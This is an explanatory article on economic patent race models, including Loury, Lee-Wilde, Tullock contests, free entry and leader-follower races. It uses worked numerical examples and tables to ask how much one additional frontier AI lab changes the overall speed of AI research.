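# Patent race models and the effect of one more competitor on the speed of AI research

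## What one more competitor could change in a research race

A patent race is a contest in which several firms do research towards the same discovery, and the first to make it takes all or most of the reward. Economists have studied such races with mathematical models since the late 1970s, largely to find out whether more competitors bring a discovery sooner. Since 2016, and especially in 2026, researchers have applied such models to frontier labs, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

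For frontier labs, the models bear on the familiar argument that if we don't build it, someone else will. One version is about who builds the technology. An essay in Time describes the worry that if a careful lab does not sprint ahead, someone less responsible will. Another version is about timing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". (By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted the whole industry to slow down.) The timing version implies that the field would move at about the same speed without any one lab. Whether that is true depends on how much the lab contributes and on what its rivals do once it has gone.

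### How research rates add up

The prize is the value of winning the race, whether from a patent, a market lead or anything else. A firm's discovery rate is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has yet. Economists call this the hazard rate, although Gilbert (2006) thinks "success rate" is the better name in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation. If the rate is a constant h, the probability that the firm has succeeded by time t is 1 − e⁻ʰᵗ, and its average time to success is 1/h.

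Now let several firms work independently. The probability that none of them has succeeded by time t is the product of their separate probabilities of failure, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The rates therefore add. Their sum is the total research rate, and in the simplest models

expected wait = 1 / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

Suppose four labs each have a discovery rate of 0.1 a year. Alone, each would need ten years on average. Together they have a total rate of 0.4, which gives an expected wait of two and a half years and a 33% chance of a discovery in the first year. If a fifth identical lab joins and the others carry on as before, the total rate rises to 0.5. The expected wait falls to two years, and the first-year chance rises to 39%. Each lab's own chance of winning drops from a quarter to a fifth.

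One more lab shortens the expected wait by less when more labs are already competing, even if those labs don't react. A second lab cuts the wait from ten years to five, while a tenth cuts it by about six weeks.

### The response ratio

Usually somebody does react. The response ratio measures by how much:

response ratio = change in the total research rate when a firm enters / the entrant's own discovery rate.

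The table works through the four labs above, each with a rate of 0.1 before a fifth lab enters, also at 0.1.

| Response ratio | Each rival's rate after entry | Total research rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 1 year 8 months |

At a ratio of 0, the entrant's research only replaces work that others would have done. Between 0 and 1, rivals cut back by less than the entrant adds. At 1, they do not react, and the field gains exactly what the entrant brings. Above 1, they speed up, so total research grows by more than the entrant's own contribution. The ratio can also be negative, if rivals cut back by more than the entrant adds.

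The same arithmetic applies when a lab leaves. If the lab supplies a share s of the total research rate and the response ratio is r, its exit multiplies the expected wait by 1/(1 − rs). If a lab with 5% of the total leaves and its rivals do not react, the wait grows by about 5%. It grows by the same amount if a lab with 25% leaves and its rivals make up four fifths of the loss. Either case would fit Amodei's "nearly as fast". In the first, the exit matters little because the lab is small, but several such labs leaving together would matter. In the second, rivals replace most of the lost research, and might continue to do so.

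People who use the argument often support it by saying that rivals will continue regardless. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Taken literally, his claim means that the rival's pace does not depend on anyone else's, which implies a response ratio of 1. A pause would then slow the total by everything the pausing side had contributed. The pausing side would lose its chance of coming first, which was Bessent's actual concern, but that is separate from the arrival date.

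*AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that even if many people are building AI fast, going fast may not be the best selfish choice for each of them. It adds that assuming rivals won't change course becomes a reason not to try to coordinate with them. If some labs hurry mainly because others do, one lab's exit could slow the rest, and the ratio for a departure would be above 1.

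### Five ways an entrant acts on total speed

An entrant adds its own effort and also changes its rivals' reasons to hurry. The simple sum of rates captures only the first effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls one such reason business stealing: a lab that arrives earlier improves its odds of the prize at the other labs' expense, without enlarging the prize for the industry as a whole. An additional lab gives each of the others one more rival to take from, but a firm that sees its odds fall may also decide that the race is worth less effort. A leader may not respond at all, since Gilbert notes that in some models an entrant that starts far enough behind should have no effect on the leader's pace.

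The effect of another lab also depends a good deal on whether it takes chips, staff and capital from the others. In Gan's model, every lab has its own computing power, so an added lab takes nothing from the others. Gan contrasts this with a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which labs draw on a fixed pool of industry resources. Even with a fixed pool, the response ratio can still be above 0. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of research. Suppose discovery rates follow that square-root rule and four labs hold 25 units of computing power each. Their rates are proportional to 5, for a total of 20. If a fifth lab enters and the same 100 units are split evenly, each lab has 20 units and a rate of about 4.5. The total rises to about 22.4 because each unit produces more in a smaller lab, giving a response ratio of roughly 0.5.

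In that example, the new entrant also makes every lab about a tenth slower. Its entry speeds up progress if progress depends on independent attempts, any of which might succeed, but slows it if progress depends on how fast the best-equipped lab can advance. Much of the disagreement about AI labs is over which of these descriptions is closer to the truth.

An entrant also reduces its rivals' profits by taking customers and pushing down prices. This leaves them with less money for research and perhaps a smaller reward for winning the race. But it can also give them more reason to do research, because they would earn less without innovating.

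Finally, an entrant spreads knowledge. Economists call knowledge that passes from one firm to others and makes their progress cheaper a spillover. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave an early description of how this happens: any productive use of information reveals some of it, and people who change employers carry it with them. The paper also treated existing information as the main input to new invention, apart from the inventor's talent. A lab that publishes, or whose staff leave for competitors, can therefore add more to total progress than its own discoveries. The same leakage makes a discovery worth less to the lab that makes it, which reduces the lab's incentive to pay for research.

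### Schumpeter and Arrow

Economists argued about how competition affects innovation well before anyone modeled a patent race. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter held that the large firm had become "the most powerful engine" of economic progress, partly through practices that look restrictive at any given moment. He argued that a secure market position protects a firm against temporary disorder and gives it room to plan. He also thought that perfectly free entry into a new field may stop anyone from entering it, because whoever bears the cost of something new faces full competition from the start.

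Arrow compared incentives directly and came to the opposite view. He considered an invention that lowers the unit cost of a product from c to c′. A monopolist who earned profit P before the invention and P′ after it gains only P′ − P. In a competitive industry, an outside inventor who charges producers a royalty can collect all of P′, if the invention is large enough that even the new monopoly price would be below the old cost c. The monopolist's gain is smaller by P, the profit it was already making. Later economists named this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

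For example, suppose buyers demand 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 10, the best monopoly price is 55 and the profit is 2,025. The monopolist gains only 1,625 from the invention because it already earned 400, while the outside inventor gains the full 2,025.

For a smaller invention, which cuts the cost only to 50, the inventor cannot charge a full monopoly price, because producers could go back to the old method. It can charge a royalty of at most 10 on each of the 40 units that the competitive industry sells, or 400 in total. The monopolist's profit rises from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. The absolute gap between the two gains is smaller than before, but the inventor's incentive is now almost twice the monopolist's.

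Arrow's result assumes that the inventor can charge for every use of the invention and that the monopolist faces no threat of entry, even from someone with a better technology. Both assumptions often fail. Gilbert shows that when the second fails, a monopolist that might lose its position to a rival inventor has its whole monopoly profit to defend, and may then outspend the challenger. When the first fails, Arrow conceded, monopoly might have an advantage if it let a firm keep more of the value of its invention. In Gilbert's survey of the theory, competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when an innovator has exclusive rights and generally weakens it when others may independently find and use the same thing, with important exceptions in both cases.

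Neither Schumpeter nor Arrow asked what happens when a fifth firm joins four others. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition than to monopoly if new firms could enter with their own innovations. A handful of AI labs that keep overtaking one another would also count as closer to competition. Schumpeter's and Arrow's arguments give reasons the response ratio could be higher or lower, but no estimate of its value.

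### How AI differs from a patent race

The first lab to reach a given level of AI capability does not get a patent on it. The lab may have a head start while its methods stay secret, but other labs can reach the same level independently or by imitation and sell the result. This makes AI closer to Gilbert's case without exclusive rights, in which rivals reduce the reward. A lab that falls behind also has some reason to continue, because coming second can still be profitable.

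A patent race ends with the discovery, whereas AI labs release one model after another and customers can switch to a later one. Gan represents this with a prize that depends on when each lab arrives but does not automatically go to the first. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55%, compared with one third when all three are level. A stronger AI model can also help with the research that leads to the next, so being ahead can help a lab get further ahead, an effect that patent race models with constant discovery rates leave out. Adding up the labs' rates also becomes less straightforward, because two labs that each work out the same step in secret have not moved the field two steps forward.

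The largest difference between an AI race and an ordinary patent race is that AI development might cause a catastrophe that destroys every developer's payoff, even for those who had no part in causing it. In an ordinary patent race, the loser loses its research spending and the prize. A lab that hurries AI development keeps the private gain from finishing early but, as Gan stresses, bears only part of the added danger.

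The prospect of a shared catastrophe can also change how rivals react. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out a simple case with two sides, each of which either builds or refrains. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W, but with probability q the winner loses control of its AI and both sides get −D instead. If neither builds, both get zero. A side that builds while the other refrains has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

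Below the threshold, each side builds regardless of what the other does. Above it, each side prefers not to build if it trusts the other not to, but would still build if it expected the other to. One side's withdrawal could then lead the other to withdraw too. Real labs choose among many speeds and cannot easily check on each other, so the threshold is no guide to policy, but it does show that a rival won't necessarily fill the gap when a competitor withdraws.

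A new competitor's effect on danger can also differ from its effect on speed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which only the leading firm's technology creates the risk of disaster, so a trailing firm adds danger only if it induces the leader to go further. In one version of Gan's model, each lab adds a fixed danger of its own, and a newcomer can raise the total risk without bringing the technology any closer.

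### Kinds of evidence

Nobody observes a lab's discovery rate directly, so all the evidence on the response ratio is indirect. Mathematical models derive the rivals' reaction from stated assumptions, and different assumptions give different answers. In experiments, researchers set the number of competitors and measure effort, but the stakes are usually modest. Other industries offer real stakes and long records, but the number of firms and the amount of research affect each other. For example, Gilbert notes that only a concentrated industry may earn enough to cover high entry costs, so a correlation between concentration and research need not show what an additional firm would do. The history of AI covers the right industry, but it includes few entries by major labs, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

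## Races in which only current effort counts

The earliest patent race models are memoryless, meaning that a firm's chance of making the discovery this month depends only on what it does this month. A firm that has tried for five years without success therefore has no lead over a newcomer. This assumption suits a search in which firms learn little from failed attempts, but it suits AI badly wherever progress builds on earlier progress. Its advantage is simplicity. Because the race looks the same every day until somebody wins it, a single discovery rate describes a firm's whole plan.

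Two models of this kind make opposite predictions about how firms react to one more competitor. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research once, at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept nearly everything else but had firms pay continuously until one of them won. An extra rival increases total research in both models. In Loury's, it generally makes each firm do less research, whereas in Lee and Wilde's it makes each firm do more.

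### The two payoffs

Let V be the prize, h the firm's own discovery rate, a the combined rate of its rivals, and r the discount rate, which measures how quickly money loses value to the firm by arriving later. The race ends at the rate a + h. A dollar that arrives when the race ends is worth (a + h)/(r + a + h) today, and the firm is the one that wins it with probability h/(a + h). Multiplying the two gives

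expected prize = Vh / (r + a + h).

The discount rate enters the formula as another rival would, because delay reduces the value of the prize much as the risk of losing does.

A higher discovery rate costs more. Call the cost C(h). If the firm pays it once, at the start, as in Loury's race, its expected profit is

Vh / (r + a + h) − C(h).

If it pays C(h) every year until the race ends, as in Lee and Wilde's, the bill depends on how long the race lasts. A payment of one dollar a year until somebody wins has an expected present value of 1/(r + a + h), so the expected profit becomes

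(Vh − C(h)) / (r + a + h).

In both papers, firms choose how much to spend, and that spending determines their discovery rate. This is equivalent to choosing a discovery rate and paying its cost.

### Why the reactions differ

In Loury's race, a little more effort raises the expected prize at the rate V(a + r)/(r + a + h)². The firm adds effort until this gain no longer exceeds the extra cost. As rivals' combined rate a grows, the gain first rises and then falls, peaking where a + r equals h. Two or more identical firms are always past the peak, because each firm's rivals together do at least as much as the firm itself. One more rival then makes any given effort less likely to decide the race, but doesn't reduce its cost, because the firm spends the money before it learns who won. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) gives this as the reason each firm in Loury's race invests less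 when it faces more rivals.

Total effort still rises when a new firm joins. Suppose instead that the other firms cut back by exactly enough to keep the total unchanged. Each would then supply a smaller share of that total, so an extra unit of effort would be worth more to it than before. That unit would cost no more than before, provided the cost of extra effort doesn't rise as a firm does less. Every firm would therefore want to do more, and the total would end up higher. Loury's general proof needs a stability condition, which in effect rules out rivals who overreact to one another.

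Lee and Wilde's firms stop paying when someone else wins. An added rival therefore lowers the expected reward and the expected bill together, and it isn't obvious which matters more. Hoernig (2004), in *On the Community Patent*, a study of European patent policy that uses their model, has a compact way to see the answer. At the firm's best choice,

cost of a little more effort = V − W,

where W is the value to the firm of still being in an undecided race. Winning exchanges something worth W for something worth V, so that difference is what extra effort buys. More rivals lower W. They don't change V, and so the difference grows and each firm works harder.

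Economists call efforts strategic substitutes when more effort by one firm makes another want to do less, and strategic complements when it makes the other want to do more. Efforts are substitutes in Loury's race with several similar firms, where the response ratio is below 1, and complements in Lee and Wilde's, where the ratio is above 1.

### A worked example

Take a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10% a year and a cost of h²/2, so that each further unit of speed costs more than the last. With n identical firms, a equals (n − 1)h. Loury's condition for the best choice becomes

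(n − 1)h + r = h(nh + r)²,

and Lee and Wilde's becomes

(n − ½)h² − (n − 1 − r)h − r = 0.

With a single firm, the up-front equation has the exact solution h = 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1. The table gives the other solutions. The ratio in each row is for the last firm to join.

| Firms | Up-front cost: each firm's rate | Total rate | Response ratio | Running cost: each firm's rate | Total rate | Response ratio |
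|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 0.36 | 0.36 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.70 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 3.45 | 1.18 |

When a third firm joins the up-front race, its own rate is 0.463, but the total rises by only 0.393 because the two older firms slow down, offsetting about 15% of the newcomer's rate. In the running-cost race, the older firms speed up and add another 28% of the newcomer's rate to the total. The levels in the two halves of the table aren't comparable, because firms pay h²/2 once in the up-front race and every year in the running-cost race.

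Both ratios fall as more firms enter. For a tenth firm, the ratios would be 0.58 with up-front costs and 1.06 with running costs. In this example, no firm in the running-cost race chooses a rate above 1, because V − W cannot exceed V, so firms already close to 1 have little room to speed up.

Going from one firm to two raises effort in both races, including Loury's, where the rate rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A lone firm is certain to win the prize eventually, so more effort only brings it forward, which is worth 10% a year. With a rival, the firm could lose the prize altogether. At a rate of 0.4 and with no competitor, a little more effort is worth 0.1/0.5², or 0.40 per unit, which equals its cost. Against one competitor with a rate of 0.5, the same effort is worth 0.6/1.0², or 0.60 per unit. Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz had earlier found something similar for a single firm facing a fixed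 threat of being beaten. Reinganum reports their result as showing that more rivalry may at first shorten the firm's chosen development time, but lengthens it past some point.

The effect of adding a second competitor is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding a fifth or sixth. Several labs are already at the frontier of AI, so the lower rows of the table are the relevant ones.

### The Tullock contest

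A third model, which economists also use for lobbying and advertising, drops the element of time altogether. In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, each of n contestants spends some amount x and wins the prize with a probability equal to its share of all spending. With X as the total, a contestant earns Vx/X − x. Extra spending stops paying when V(X − x)/X² = 1, and if everyone is identical this gives

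spending per contestant = (n − 1)V/n².

Each contestant spends a quarter of the prize when there are two, two ninths when there are three, and three sixteenths when there are four. Total spending is (n − 1)V/n, where n is the number of contestants and V is the value of the prize. It rises from half of the prize with two contestants to two thirds with three and three quarters with four, but never exceeds the prize.

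*Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes that a firm's probability of winning Loury's race takes the same form as in a Tullock contest, and *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) states that the race and the contest are strategically equivalent if firms are patient. A patient firm hurries only because another firm might win first, so a lone contestant spends almost nothing. A lone firm in Loury's race still wants its prize early if it is impatient.

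If discovery rates are proportional to spending, as in the Tullock contest, the nth contestant's response ratio is n/(n − 1)². That is 0.75 for the third, 0.44 for the fourth and 0.12 for the tenth, well below the ratios in Loury's race. The ratios differ because every unit of effort costs the same in the Tullock contest, and in a crowded field an entrant's spending replaces other spending almost one for one. In the worked example, the cost rises with the square of the rate, as it does under Gan's square-root rule for AI research, so each further cut in effort saves incumbents less.

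Firms may also see how much others have invested before deciding how much to invest themselves. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that total investment rises when later entrants get more information about earlier investments. Early firms invest more, partly because their choices now influence later firms. In the extreme case, a single early mover may invest so heavily that nobody else enters. An industry whose companies announce their spending plans may therefore do more research than one with the same number of companies working in secret.

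### Free entry

The calculations so far take the number of firms as given. Under free entry, firms keep joining until one more would make no profit, and this can make the response ratio exactly 0.

Suppose every firm in the worked example must also pay 0.15 to set up a laboratory. Before that expense, each firm in the up-front race expects to earn 0.204 if there are three firms and 0.146 if there are four, so three enter and a fourth stays out. If one of the three withdraws, an equally good outsider can expect to earn 0.204 before the setup cost, so it joins and the total rate returns to 1.39. In the running-cost race the corresponding profits are 0.191 and 0.138, so there is again room for three firms, and a newcomer again restores the total. This happens in both races even though rivals reduce each other's effort in the up-front race and increase it in the running-cost race.

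The argument holds only if there is a setup cost or an initial range over which larger research programs are more efficient. If returns diminish from the start, Loury finds that profits remain positive for any finite number of firms, so firms would keep entering.

*Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2014) proves the general result for games in which a firm's profit depends only on its own action and the sum of all firms' actions. The research races above are games of this kind. A firm's maximum profit falls as the total rises, so the marginal entrant breaks even at only one total. If a firm already in the race merges, gets a subsidy or changes its aims, other firms enter or leave until the total returns to that level. In a research race, cooperation among some firms therefore draws in more firms and leaves the long-run rate of innovation unchanged. The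 result also holds in a later version, *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019), which replaces the identical entrants with a few large firms and a fringe of many small ones that ignore their own influence on the total.

In this case, the argument that "someone else will" do the research holds exactly, because a lab that joins takes a place another would have filled, and a lab that leaves opens a place for another. Amodei's claim that research would move "nearly as fast" without one lab would then follow even if that lab were large.

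A firm can have a strong private motive to enter a race even if it would speed up the discovery very little. In the up-front race, a fourth firm would have an expected prize of 0.236. Its entry would bring the discovery forward by about seven weeks on average, raising the expected present value of the discovery from 0.933 to 0.944. Only about 0.012 of the newcomer's expected prize therefore comes from greater speed, and the rest comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning. *Distributional Competition* (2026) describes the same gap in a more general race, where firms value the whole prize but a planner acting for society values only the acceleration beyond what the other firms would have achieved anyway. Loury concluded that, from society's point of view, each firm invests too much and too many firms enter. Both conclusions still hold when Lee and Wilde change how firms pay.

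Whether the ratio for AI is anywhere near 0 depends on how well the assumptions hold. One assumption is that the replacement is as good as the firm it replaces. If the best outsider in the up-front race has research costs 1.5 times those of the three incumbents, it expects to earn 0.159 when an incumbent leaves, which is just enough to cover the setup cost, so it joins. The total recovers to 1.30, and the response ratio for the departure is 0.19. If the outsider's costs are instead twice the incumbents', it would earn only 0.131, so it stays out. The total drops to 1.00, the ratio is 0.85, and the expected wait is 39% longer than it was with three firms. A moderate change in one outsider's costs therefore takes the model from almost full replacement to hardly any. Anderson and colleagues make the general point that their result fails when entrants differ, and that a fall in one firm's costs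 then raises the total.

A firm that replaces a departing one must also be able to hire and buy on the same terms. Frontier AI labs need advanced chips and experienced researchers, of whom there are few, and newcomers may not be able to get either at the old price. This weakens the case for assuming free entry but does not by itself make a departure important. A lab that closes releases its chips and staff, and if both were scarce, the remaining labs can absorb them and speed up, which would fill the gap without a new entrant.

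The theorem also needs some firm that is close to indifferent between joining the race and staying out. There may be no such firm if the know-how or capital required keeps others out and lets the incumbents earn comfortable returns. Some labs also have founders with motives besides profit. The theorem can still apply if the firms close to indifferent are profit-seeking, because a lab with a mission then displaces one of them. If every plausible founder is motivated by something other than profit, the break-even condition no longer determines how much research gets done.

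Free entry describes where an industry eventually settles, but a newcomer doesn't drive out firms that have already paid their setup costs. Until the next round of investment, a fourth firm in the example has a response ratio of 0.73 or 1.18, even if the ratio eventually falls to 0. Replacing a firm that leaves is also slow. A replacement that takes two years to organize would usually come too late, because with two firms left in the up-front race, there is only a 14% chance that the prize is still open by then.

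Finally, the theorem assumes that rivals' effort always hurts a firm. Anderson and colleagues exclude cases in which a firm may benefit from its rivals' progress by copying their discoveries. The theorem also assumes that a rival affects other firms only through how much effort it makes, which would be false if some labs were more likely than others to cause a shared catastrophe.

### Reinganum's races and the value of coming second

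Loury's firms decide once, and Lee and Wilde's choose a constant rate. Reinganum's 1982 model lets firms change their effort at every moment in response to the date and to what everyone has learned so far. Each firm chooses how fast to build up knowledge, and its cost rises with the square of that rate. Each unit of knowledge has the same chance of completing the invention. Firms keep their findings private, and everyone stops at a fixed final date if nobody has succeeded. *Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum 1981) instead treats findings as a public good.

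When the winner gets everything, more rivals raise each firm's effort at every moment before the final date. If that date is far off, each firm's effort is proportional to 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 0.67 for two firms, 0.80 for three and 0.86 for four. Lee and Wilde's model gives the same numbers in the worked example if the discount rate is close to zero. Letting firms adjust their effort during the race therefore hardly matters here, because in a memoryless race they have no reason to react to past effort. Effort in Reinganum's model does rise over time, but Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, traces this to the final date and to the model's discounting of costs but not rewards. Without these two features, effort is constant.

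Reinganum's model also rewards the losers, who can imitate the invention immediately and at no cost. A higher payoff for imitators slows every firm and can reverse the effect of rivalry. In her example, the winner and imitators earn the same amount, which falls from 44% of a patent's value with two firms to 16% with four, and each firm does less research as the number of firms grows. The example combines two changes, because the reward is open to every firm and also shrinks as firms enter.

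Doraszelski holds the winner's reward fixed and varies the loser's. In a two-firm race with running costs, the winner gets 0.23 and the interest rate is 5%. If the loser gets nothing, each firm succeeds at a rate of about 0.17 a year. If imitation is free, so that the loser also gets 0.23, each firm's rate is only 0.07, because either firm's success benefits both. Solving the same equations for a lone firm gives 0.11. When the winner takes all, adding a second firm therefore cuts the expected wait from nine years to three, and the second firm's response ratio is about 1.34. When imitation is free, the wait falls only to about seven years, and the ratio is about 0.49.

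Doraszelski and Hoernig both show that firms' efforts are complements if staying in the undecided race is worth more to a firm than losing it, and substitutes if it is worth less. In the first case, a firm speeds up when its rivals do, to avoid losing. In the second, it slows down, because it gains when the race ends, whoever wins. In the worked example with running costs, the dividing line is where second place is worth 64% of first prize, which is also what the race is worth to a firm with no rivals. Another competitor makes the others speed up below that share and slow down above it.

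Hoernig's version includes the profit that a firm earns during the race. In it, a large enough first prize always makes efforts complements, if the runner-up's payoff stays the same. Expecting an enormous reward for the first very capable AI system would therefore push the ratio up, while expecting several labs to get there within months of one another and share the market would push it down. Since AI labs do sell second- and third-best models, Lee and Wilde's winner-take-all figures probably overstate how much a newcomer spurs the others, even if their assumption about how labs pay for research is right.

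### How AI labs pay

Reinganum considered it more realistic to assume that firms pay running costs, because they can and would stop developing an invention once a rival had patented it. An expense is a running cost if the firm would no longer bear it after a competitor won.

An AI lab has both up-front and running costs. It orders chips and reserves data centers long before it uses them, and it can't cancel all of this when a rival succeeds. It pays for staff, electricity and rented computing only while the work continues. Loury's firms get nothing back from their up-front spending if they lose, but a lab can still use its chips to serve customers, train a different model or earn rent from another company. The more of the chips' value it can recover, the closer the purchase comes to a running cost.

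If each firm in the worked example pays half of h²/2 at the start and the other half every year until someone wins, two firms choose a rate of 0.55 each and three choose 0.54. The third firm's response ratio is 0.95, so its rivals hardly react. The even split is arbitrary, and a longer race would give the yearly payments more weight. But a blend of the two founding models can produce a ratio near 1 without special tuning, because the two reactions largely cancel.

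Chips that labs have already bought also limit how fast they can respond to a new competitor. In Loury's model, firms know how many rivals they will face before they invest. An AI lab that meets an unexpected newcomer has already settled much of its computing capacity for the next year or more. To that extent, its pace doesn't change and the ratio is temporarily close to 1. The effects Loury describes would appear when labs next order chips.

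The running-cost model assumes that one firm's success ends the others' spending, which isn't true of AI labs. A newcomer therefore doesn't shorten the period for which the other labs pay, and the saving that made Lee and Wilde's firms willing to work harder is smaller. After a rival succeeds, the other labs' choices depend on how far behind they are and whether they can still overtake it, which a memoryless model cannot represent.

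## Races with a leader and followers

Research usually builds on earlier research, so a firm that began sooner or worked faster may be closer to the goal than its rivals. The race then has a leader and one or more followers, or laggards. An entrant's effect on the others depends on how far behind it starts. In the examples below, the effect ranges from none to nearly doubling an incumbent's pace.

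### How a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a very small lead can be decisive. In its simplest model, a firm's discovery rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and every active firm pays the same amount per year. The prize would cover the research costs of one firm, but not those of two firms that both continue to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

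If both firms carried on, the one with the head start would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. It would then be certain to stay, and the other firm would have to leave with its spending wasted. The later firm can foresee this, so it never starts. Keeping a rival out of the race by being ahead is called pre-emption. It happens here even though discovery is random and the later firm might have had almost as good a chance of winning.

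The result depends on the size of the prize. If the prize would repay both firms, the follower stays in regardless of the leader. The result also requires that the follower cannot overtake the leader in accumulated knowledge.

### Counting the steps left

Another model in the same paper makes leapfrogging possible. Progress is certain, and the first firm to complete a given number of steps wins. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step or take two, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Firms see how far their rivals have got, but not what those rivals are doing in the current period.

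Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps taken together cost 20. An incumbent has three steps left. Alone, it would take one step at a time and spend 15. The table shows what happens when another firm could enter.

| Entrant's steps left | Entrant's first move | Incumbent's first move | Expected periods until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | – | One step | 3 |
| 5 or more | Stays out | One step | 3 |
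| 4 | Stays out (78%) or takes two steps (22%) | One step (67%) or two steps (33%) | 2.5 |
| 3 | Two steps | Two steps | 2 |

An entrant two steps behind cannot catch up before the incumbent responds, so it stays out and the incumbent ignores it. If the entrant is only one step behind, both firms have to be unpredictable. The entrant would catch up if the incumbent were sure to go slowly, but if the incumbent were sure to go fast, the entrant would stay out, and the incumbent could then save money by going slowly. The entrant wins about 8% of the time, which is just enough to cover its expected costs.

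When the firms are level, each spends 40 for an even chance of winning 100. The firms duplicate each other's research, since either could have finished in two periods without the other. The entrant matters only because it makes the incumbent hurry. The response ratio has no direct counterpart in a race like this, because the finish date depends on the fastest firm's rate, not on the sum of the firms' rates.

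A larger prize makes a close race fiercer but does not bring in a firm that is two steps behind. Doubling the prize raises the incumbent's chance of hurrying from 33% to 75% when the entrant is one step behind. More frequent information about rivals reduces competition, so secrecy can keep a follower in the race. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, shortening the period in which firms cannot see each other's work also shrinks the gap that a follower can hope to close. As that period approaches zero, any lead becomes decisive.

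In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), firms take turns and can move any distance they are willing to pay for. The winner in the model often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Rivalry can affect the winner only at the start, when two closely matched firms both have a chance. The firm that moves first then jumps far enough ahead to make its rival give up.

A firm gains an advantage in this model by being closer to the goal, valuing the prize more, being more patient or doing research more efficiently. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) covers the case in which progress depends on a power of spending. If progress depends on the square root of spending and the firms are equally patient, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the goal and still make the rival give up. An entrant with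 few achievements but a very determined backer may therefore be a more serious competitor than it looks.

The effect of a departure varies just as much, depending on which firm leaves. In the example with steps, nothing changes if a firm two steps behind gives up its plans. If one of two level firms leaves, the other takes three periods instead of two. If the incumbent leaves and the best outsider has five steps left, discovery takes five periods instead of three.

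### When progress comes in uncertain stages

These outcomes are stark because nothing in the race is left to chance. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro 1985, published in a journal in 1987) instead divides Lee and Wilde's race into two memoryless stages, both of which a firm must complete to win. In this model, a follower can catch up through luck as well as effort.

In a staged version of the earlier running-cost example, a firm's rate is the rate at which it completes its current stage. Two firms each start at a rate of 0.35. When one completes the first stage, its rate rises to 0.47 and the other's falls to 0.25. If the follower then catches up, both rates rise to 0.70.

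The leader speeds up after its first success because it is closer to the prize, while the follower slows down because it has less to gain from finishing a stage that its rival has already finished. When the follower catches up, both firms have more to gain from the next success, the former leader because it has lost its advantage and the former follower because that success would now bring the whole prize. Each firm also works even harder in response to the other's extra effort.

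Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up when the follower draws level. In their simulations, a firm that fell behind after its rival's first success never increased its effort, but they also construct a case in which both firms speed up after that success. A follower may drop out if fixed costs are high or the prize is small, and the leader may then slow down because it no longer has a rival.

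The table extends the same example to races with more stages or firms and shows what an entrant adds from different starting points. Every incumbent has one stage left.

| Incumbents | Entrant's stages left | Each incumbent's rate | Entrant's rate | Expected wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No entrant | 0.36 | – | 33.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 8.6 |
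| 2 | No entrant | 0.70 | – | 8.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 4.9 |

A lone incumbent hardly reacts to an entrant two stages behind it. That entrant's place in the race is worth only 0.3% of the prize, so a fixed cost of 0.2% of the prize per year would keep it out. An entrant one stage behind makes a lone incumbent work 31% harder, but it makes two incumbents already racing each other work only 2% harder.

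The effect of losing a competitor also depends on its position. With two leaders and one follower a stage behind, the expected wait is 8.1 months. It rises to 8.6 months if the follower leaves and to 19.7 months if a leader leaves. The response ratio cannot summarize the follower's effect in one number, because the follower's rate of final discovery is zero until it catches up.

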